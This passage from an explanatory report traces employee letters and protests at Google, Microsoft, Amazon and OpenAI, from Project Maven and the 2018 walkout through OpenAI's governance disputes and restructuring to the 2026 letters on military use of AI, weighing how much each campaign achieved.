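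Google's rivals OpenAI and Meta had already dropped a blanket ban on military use, in January 2024, and opened models to US defence agencies that November, respectively. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) stressed the political timing, since Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration two weeks earlier. Any of these factors may have influenced Google's decision more than staff opinion did. A Google spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's questions about the company's weapons and surveillance policies.

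People therefore cite Maven for opposite purposes. Those who favour employee letters cite it as a case in which a company gave up a contract and a senior manager blamed the backlash. The privacy advocacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) treats Google's later change of policy as a broken promise. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) goes further and argues that the conditions for the 2018 success no longer exist. It says that Google did not need military revenue then, but that by 2026, when it signed a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, the market was worth tens of billions of dollars and competitors had accepted similar terms.

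Both uses are fair because Google made two concessions. It let a contract expire, which was final, and it adopted a policy that it could later abandon. The policy lasted six years and eight months. Employees had no way to enforce it, such as a contract term or an outside body with power over changes.

The protest against Maven may also have strengthened Silicon Valley's defence sector. Tiku and De Vynck report that investors and executives in the sector often describe the opposition as a turning point for their industry.

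### The walkout and forced arbitration

Google's staff won a more lasting change to their own conditions of employment. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive accused of sexual misconduct, a $90 million exit package. *Collective Action and Employee Prosocial Activism* (2021), a law review article, traces the staff walkout of 1 November to such reports. According to Belfield, 20,000 employees and contractors took part.

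One of their demands was an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that makes employees take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A week later Google dropped the requirement for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 it did so for all disputes with its employees. The change did not automatically cover contractors employed by other firms. Google did not meet the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board.

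Microsoft ended forced arbitration for harassment claims in 2017 and Uber in early 2018, both before Google did, as the MeToo movement drew attention to the practice. The walkout therefore probably affected when Google dropped the practice more than whether it did, at least for harassment claims. Google's later decision to end forced arbitration for every kind of dispute is easier to credit to employees, some of whom had kept campaigning for it.

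Google's move to optional arbitration later gained legal backing, unlike the AI Principles. Alphabet's shareholders sued over the misconduct cases, and a 2020 settlement committed the company to keeping arbitration optional in harassment and discrimination disputes. In 2022 Congress gave people across the United States the right to take sexual harassment and assault claims to court whatever their contracts said, so Google could not reverse that part of the change on its own.

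### Microsoft and Amazon in 2019

In February 2019, Microsoft employees tried and failed to repeat the success of the Maven letter. They opposed a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for US soldiers. The army wanted the headsets to "increase lethality", and the signers objected that they had not agreed to develop weapons. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 290 signatures, about 0.2 per cent of Microsoft's more than 130,000 staff.

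Within days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the request, saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Microsoft had said the previous autumn that it would keep working with the military and that staff who objected could ask to move to other projects.

The small number of signatures is one explanation for the difference from Google, but the companies also had different customers. Belfield's point about consumer firms and bad publicity applied less to Microsoft, because much of its business came from companies and governments. Refusing the contract might have worried those buyers more than the contract worried consumers. In 2021 the army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. The letter played no obvious part in Anduril's takeover of the programme in 2025, which followed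 years of technical trouble and complaints from soldiers of headaches and nausea.

Amazon employees used a shareholder resolution as well as an open letter. Late in 2018, a group who had received stock as part of their pay filed the resolution, which asked the company to report on how it would deal with climate change and reduce its dependence on fossil fuels. In April 2019 they published an open letter supporting it, which more than 8,700 colleagues eventually signed. The board opposed the resolution and it failed in May, but it won about 30 per cent of the vote, including support from investors who did not work at Amazon.

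The group then planned a walkout for 20 September. The day before, Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, pledged that the company would reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040 and announced an order for 100,000 electric vans. Employees had asked for zero emissions by 2030 and an end to special services for oil and gas companies, but Amazon refused to drop those customers.

The date of the announcement suggests that the planned walkout influenced it, but the content must have taken longer to prepare. In February, after the resolution but before the open letter, Amazon had led a $700 million investment in Rivian, the maker of the vans. Investors and a worldwide climate strike were also adding pressure. Amazon kept the 2040 target, but its reported emissions rose from about 51 million tonnes in 2019 to about 68 million in 2024 as the business grew.

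### Microsoft's Israeli military contracts, 2025

Six years after the HoloLens letter, Microsoft did withdraw services from a military customer. No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service and run by current and former employees, had been demanding that the company end all its contracts with the Israeli military. Its members circulated a petition, interrupted executives' speeches and later occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of them.

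In May 2025 Microsoft said that its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a new review. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

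Smith thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting and did not credit the protesters. The timing partly supports crediting the reporting, since Microsoft had resisted months of protest but acted within seven weeks of the article. But the reporters had relied on leaked company documents and on sources that included Microsoft employees, so staff contributed in ways other than signing letters. The campaign may also have made the article harder to ignore. Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians, which made its decision a narrower step than Google's decision to leave Maven. The practical effect was limited because, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data out soon after the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

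### What researchers have counted

Six or seven famous disputes are a poor sample, and researchers have tried to place them in a wider context. Belfield's 2020 analysis used theory, treating AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common political aim. Such communities tend to persuade when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers early, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought most of these conditions held in 2020 but that the opportunity might be shrinking, and warned that people who favoured working with the armed forces could become the more united side.

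In an appendix to the paper, Belfield suggests that military AI needed the consent of governments, managers and employees, which made employees "veto players" without whom nothing could change. But the HoloLens contract had already gone ahead over objections, so the idea fits only where the people who object are numerous or hard to replace. Belfield also chose the cases because they were prominent, which was reasonable for developing a theory but cannot show how often letters succeed.

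Most of the available counts come from Collective Action in Tech, an archive run by seven people. It lists 506 actions, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022). Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who helped build the archive, searched a news database for words such as "petition" or "strike" within 25 words of terms such as "employee". To be included, an action had to involve at least two current or recent technology workers and an issue that mattered outside the company. Among more than 300 actions between 2010 and 2020, they identified 25 that involved AI. Ten of those opposed particular corporate contracts.

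Besides engineers' letters, those 25 include people who label data for a few cents a task and delivery shoppers protesting about the algorithms that set their pay. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan sort workers' arguments into three kinds: that a system harms the workers themselves, that workers should have a say in how others use their work, and that the people who build a system know its dangers best. The Maven and HoloLens letters mainly made the second argument.

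It is hard to tell how much credit employees' letters deserve when a company changes its policy. In 2020 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request, but soon afterwards it banned police use of its facial recognition software. IBM and Amazon announced restrictions in the same week, during nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd and after years of research by non-profits into the technology's errors.

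Abdalla also counted actions that individuals took alone, such as resigning or leaking. A search of US newspapers for Google and Microsoft found 11,859 articles, of which 154 were relevant. These described 153 actions up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks and whistleblowing made up 22 per cent of the actions, and quiet internal protests such as petitions another 22 per cent. Working conditions were the most common cause, at 28 per cent, while opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 14 per cent.

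Reported actions at both companies peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla suggests that protesters may have been treated more harshly or newspapers may have lost interest. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reports an industry-wide drop in 2021, which Tan and Nedzhvetskaya attribute to a change in the kind of action workers were taking. Abdalla also believes that successes have become rarer. That may be right, but the counts can't confirm it because they classify actions by type and cause, not by result.

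In a statistical study, *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found that activism over social issues made activism over pay and conditions more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that employees build solidarity and come into conflict with managers during the first campaign, which leads them to organise as workers. Mazo told Tech Policy Press that companies had mostly ignored or punished the earlier protests. Employees may therefore learn how to run the next campaign even from one that fails to change a contract, although unpopular management could also provoke both kinds of protest.

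Two doctoral theses examine how companies respond to employee activism. Kessinger (2024), in *Speaking Up, Speaking Out, and Making Movements*, combines interviews with a database of white-collar activism from 2018 to 2022 and divides outcomes into big wins, partial wins and losses. Employees had used internal messaging systems to gather support faster than leaders could react, so leaders later restricted those systems. Gautam (2026), in *Three Essays on Understanding the Effectiveness of Employee Activism*, compares campaigns at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the furniture retailer Wayfair, and treats them as repeated rounds between staff and managers. The outcome recorded for a campaign can depend on when a study ends. A study of Maven ending in 2019 would have recorded a new policy on weapons, but that policy had been removed by 2025.

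### The cases nobody reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from news stories. Abdalla's data include an internal petition only if someone told a newspaper about it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge that their archive leans heavily towards the English-language press, and 58 per cent of the actions in it took place at seven American companies. They invited the public to add missing cases, but these submissions made up only about 5 per cent of the total.

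The missing cases could make letters look either more or less effective than the record shows. Employees have no reason to call a reporter when managers settle a complaint early, so the record may leave out the easiest successes. It also leaves out letters that drew a dozen or so signatures and achieved nothing. Kessinger's interviewees had turned to public protest because internal channels had failed them, so the sample would not have included employees for whom those channels worked. In a 2019 survey cited by Stanford Social Innovation Review, 38 per cent of employees at medium-sized and large firms said they had spoken up for or against their employer's actions on a controversial social issue, and newspapers can have reported very few of those cases.

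Relying on press reports also misleads researchers about why protests succeed. The data include only protests that the press covered, so researchers cannot compare them with unpublicised ones. The archives also omit similar contracts that nobody opposed, so researchers cannot estimate how much a letter raises the chance that a company will withdraw from one.

Employees may also influence a company without writing a letter. A manager who remembers Maven might decide against bidding for a contract because the staff would object, and the staff would probably never know about the contract.

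## AI company staff turn to safety and governance, 2023 to 2025

The letters at Google and Microsoft mostly concerned customers and their use of the technology. From 2023, staff at AI companies also began to organise over how the companies were run and what employees could say about the dangers of their work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was involved in all the main disputes, partly because of its unusual structure. Its founders set it up as a charity in 2015. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money, but the charity's board kept control and owed its legal duty to the charity's mission.

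### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the existing directors to appoint two new independent ones, reinstate Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and then all resign. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

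No other letter described so far achieved so much so quickly. Fewer than one in ten Google employees had signed the Maven letter, but 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed this one. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

Microsoft made the threat to resign easy to carry out. It had already offered to employ Altman and Brockman in a new subsidiary and, according to the letter, had promised jobs there to everyone at OpenAI. The staff could have moved together and continued much the same research, whereas people who threaten to resign usually have to find work individually and lose their colleagues.

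OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. The company was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to survive a long crisis. This gave them a reason to want Altman back, but it also made leaving expensive, since shares in a company without staff would be worth little. It is impossible to know how many signed out of loyalty and how many signed to protect the value of their shares.

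Signing carried little risk, because most of the managers were on the same side. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a member of the board that had dismissed Altman, also signed. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 names at one point on Monday, so the list grew by over 200 within the day, much as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. By the evening, staying off the list may have taken more courage than signing. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what each person thought about the dismissal.

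The letter's signers accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the mission, but made no safety demands about testing, research or the release of models. They also complained that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible statement of the board's duty, because OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of its principles, commits the company to stop competing with another project and help it in some circumstances.

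Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit its harm. Some people therefore saw Altman's dismissal as a safety measure, though the board did not give that as its reason. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not uphold the decision once the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft.

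### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for life. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which can be worth far more than a year's salary for an AI researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

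Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, keeping it only where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

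Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat counted 11 signers who worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier company. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which gave it some authority that the anonymous signers could not.

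The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have little duty to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose this information if confidentiality agreements did not stop them. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signers did not involve any. They asked the companies to commit to four principles.

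The first was that a company would not make or enforce agreements forbidding criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding economic benefits they had already earned. OpenAI had conceded most of this in May, so the credit belongs to the people who refused to sign such agreements, the former staff who talked to Vox, and Vox itself. Anthropic added a similar commitment to its safety policy in October 2024, after the letter, promising not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

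The second principle called for a process for raising concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees would have to be able to verify that the process was anonymous. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic set up an anonymous channel for reports that the company was breaking its own safety policy. Both are useful, but an internal channel falls well short of one that also reaches an outside body.

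Under the third, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Any company can claim to have such a culture, and outsiders would find the claim much harder to check than a specific promise like Polaroid's on South Africa.

Under the fourth and most demanding principle, a company would promise not to retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that staff should avoid disclosing more than necessary and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, the signers wanted staff to be free to go to the public.

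Companies can reasonably object that an employee might misjudge when the other routes have failed, and that a leak could help a competitor or someone trying to steal a model. The signers answered that a company could avoid most such leaks by building the process they described. No frontier company is known to have adopted the fourth principle in full, although California later gave some AI employees legal protection for reporting certain dangers to the authorities.

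### Support for a California bill

Companies were unlikely to accept all this voluntarily, so some of the same people turned to legislators. California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have allowed the state to sue developers over severe harm and protected employees who reported risks.

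Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. On 22 August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter, replied to OpenAI in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They said they had joined the company to make its systems safe, and warned that companies racing to build ever more capable AI might enable cyberattacks or biological weapons.

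A larger group backed California's AI bill on 9 September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives the exact number at publication as 113, including 37 who worked for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta).

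Those 37 signatures are the most informative, because the signers were contradicting their employers on a current political question. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed, but his position was close to the company's. Only about 0.5 per cent of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff signed. At OpenAI, which had 770 employees the year before and had grown since, the share was below 2 per cent. Many others may have agreed but kept quiet, or thought the bill was bad.

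The legislature had already passed the bill, so the letter could influence only Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Three groups that had sponsored the bill called the veto a setback for responsible AI development (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024)).

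The employees belonged to a broad coalition that included unions, Hollywood artists and more than 70 academics. Newsom also heard from AI scientists and members of Congress who opposed the bill, so he had expert support for a veto. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that kept some of SB 1047's whistleblower protection. That protection was in SB 1047 before any employee wrote in support of the bill, so the letter deserves little credit for its survival.

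### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the charity's control of its business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. The charity would receive shares and spend its money on causes such as health care and education. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that Musk had asked the judge to intervene because the attorneys general of California and Delaware might never approve OpenAI's plans, and that she had refused.

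On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit an amicus brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They argued that OpenAI was betraying the mission that had attracted them to it.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected the brief within weeks. She wrote in her order that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She was deciding whether to dismiss parts of the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the employees' inside knowledge, usually the most useful thing employees can offer, was of no use to the court. She had earlier accepted briefs from the advocacy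 group Encode and the Delaware attorney general, when she was considering whether to halt the restructuring.

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), or on whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The trial court therefore never ruled on the former employees' main complaint. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026).

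### The letter to two attorneys general

Former employees had more success with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring without waiting for Musk. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

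Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign led by the former OpenAI adviser Page Hedley, asked both of them to do so in an open letter dated 17 April. More than 30 people and organisations signed, including ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and several law professors. Two of the signatories, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, had also signed the Right to Warn letter. Nobody signed as a current employee. OpenAI's release of former staff from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024 probably made it easier to find former employees willing to sign.

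The signers based their argument on the charity's stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. They argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. In their view, control of a leading AI company is a better way to influence how AGI turns out than any sum of money, so no sale price could compensate the charity for giving up control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

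They also pointed out that the attorneys general could oversee OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it. Without that control, only shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the mission, and shareholders would usually gain more by suing for higher profits.

OpenAI argued that its structure put off investors and recruits. The letter's signers replied that the charity's purpose was never to win a commercial race. They added that if it mattered that an American company stay ahead of China, OpenAI could put its resources behind another American company. Their reply did not fully address the concern that a charity controlling a company too poor to compete may also have little influence over AGI.

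On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. Altman said the company decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general (Beaty, 2025). A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general again and said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction". But the group objected that a public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission above investors, and that the charity would lose day-to-day powers such as firing executives (Tong, 2025).

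The attorneys general negotiated until late October, when they agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring in return for commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the agreed structure with the old one and the first plan. The table gives its main findings.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
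| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Charity's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholding | Appoints directors and can remove them; approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the charity | None | Over the charity's remaining powers and the agreed commitments |
| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
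| Promise to stop competing and assist another project | Yes | Not by default | Yes, with the rest of the charter |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above a cap on investors' returns | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The most important safety term lets the charity's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but not the company's. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission.

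The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's terms for OpenAI in a signed agreement. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before its charity consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and pay for experts to help the state review the change. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A San Francisco court will settle disputes. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent, whereas Google could delete its promise on weapons at any time.

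The agreement has weaknesses. The charity keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up. When the restructuring closed, every director of the charity except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so those directors were supposed to supervise themselves. California and Delaware required the charity to have, within a year, at least one more director who was not on the company's board. The charity's right to extra shares may also give it a reason to favour fast growth over caution.

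Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) there was no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman may be a counterexample, depending on the board's motives, but it lasted only five days. Directors who wanted to halt a profitable release today would have much firmer legal backing than the 2023 board, but might face the same threat from staff with shares to protect.

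The state officials deserve most of the credit for the terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter, and hired a bank and outside lawyers to examine the deal. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. The two officials also had bargaining power that the signers lacked. Some investors could withdraw funding commitments or reclaim their money if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure, so a long court fight with two states might have been very expensive.

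The letter's influence is most plausible where the signers asked for something the officials were not already seeking. Jennings says she aimed from the start to keep the mission first, preserve the charity's control and get it a fair deal, which covers the letter's central requests. The signers' more ambitious demands, that the charity should still receive profits above the cap and should own any AGI, both failed.

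If the letter had an effect, it was most likely on OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist another project. The signers had asked the officials to preserve the promise, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later described the charter that contains it as "one of the key concessions". But the officials could have found the promise in the charter themselves, and the concession they obtained was fairly weak. California's agreement requires OpenAI only to publish the charter, and Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

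## The letters on military use of AI, February to April 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI asked their companies to insist on the same limits. By the end of April both companies had agreed to let the department use their models for any lawful purpose, although OpenAI's contract kept firmer restrictions than Google's.

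### Anthropic's refusal

The US defence department was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth ordered the department to treat the company as a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given an American company. In March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

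The two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the military should do. The German broadcaster DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But the Pentagon held that companies should not dictate how it uses their products in wartime, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

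Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

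### We Will Not Be Divided

Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon too. In the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The request was narrow, since a company could agree to it and still sell the military almost anything else.

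The list of signers grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI at 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 in total, about half of whose names were withheld from the public. A blog post, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), gave 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI by Saturday. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported a total of nearly 900 by 10 March.

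About 800 of the signers worked at Google and 100 at OpenAI. Alphabet as a whole employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signers made up about 0.4 per cent of Alphabet's workforce and at least 1 per cent of OpenAI's. Most Alphabet employees do not work on AI, so the share among those who do must have been higher.

Employees of Google and OpenAI had a good reason to sign together. If either company refused the Pentagon's terms alone, the other could take the work, and the first would have given up a contract without preventing the use its staff objected to. The signers accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They said they wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees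 sign open letter*. A public list of signers can create this common knowledge across both companies.

The list of signers made the views of some OpenAI staff common knowledge, but Google's managers needed to know what OpenAI's managers would do. Neither company's management promised to refuse if the other did, and the signers did not promise to withhold their own work. Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to do classified work earlier that week, so the Pentagon would have had another supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

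Altman seemed to side with the signers at first. On Friday 27 February, he told staff in a memo seen by Axios that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. This made signing safer for OpenAI employees, but it also made their signatures less informative.

### Other letters that week

Some Google staff privately petitioned Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons that kill people. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote the petition. He addressed it to Dean because, as he explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he thought Google could manage without a hundred ordinary research engineers but not without a handful of people it could hardly replace. The petition was meant to show Dean that colleagues would support him if he opposed a deal.

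Turner understood that Google frowned on organising openly in its large internal channels. He instead posted a message about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted who among more than 125 people had responded with a heart, and wrote to them privately. About 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two, though press reports put the number at more than 100. The signers asked for the same two limits as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. They urged Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed those limits, as quoted in Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*.

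Turner was less successful with scientists outside the company. At a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he asked its founder, Stuart Russell, for a public statement before Anthropic's deadline. In Turner's account, Russell agreed, and the interim director told the closing session that the association would poll its members, but neither the poll nor the statement followed. An association that must consult its members may be too slow to meet a two-day deadline, but Google did not sign for another two months.

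On 27 February a coalition of unions and campaign groups, including the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid, asked for much more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that they wanted Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and to tell staff about contracts with the immigration agencies. Joining the two causes could bring in people who had campaigned against deportations for months. It could also put off an engineer who worried about autonomous weapons but had no objection to immigration enforcement. Google and OpenAI staff could sign *We Will Not Be Divided* without taking a position on immigration enforcement.

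Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, also supported the narrower position, writing that no large language model in its current form should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants such weapons regulated, called Anthropic's limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct".

After Hegseth's order, workers at OpenAI, IBM, Slack and other technology and investment firms wrote to the department asking it to withdraw the designation, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Only the department could grant that request, but it did not depend on their labour as an employer does.

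### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording that Anthropic had refused.

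Whether OpenAI's contract with the department crossed the signers' red lines depends on its details. The contract forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On its own, this clause seems to let the department loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken it. The company also relies on practical barriers. Its models run only in the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. OpenAI also controls the safety software, and its security-cleared engineers monitor the work.

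The first version also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room to argue that monitoring with some constraints was allowed. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This addressed the gap Amodei had described. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use its services.

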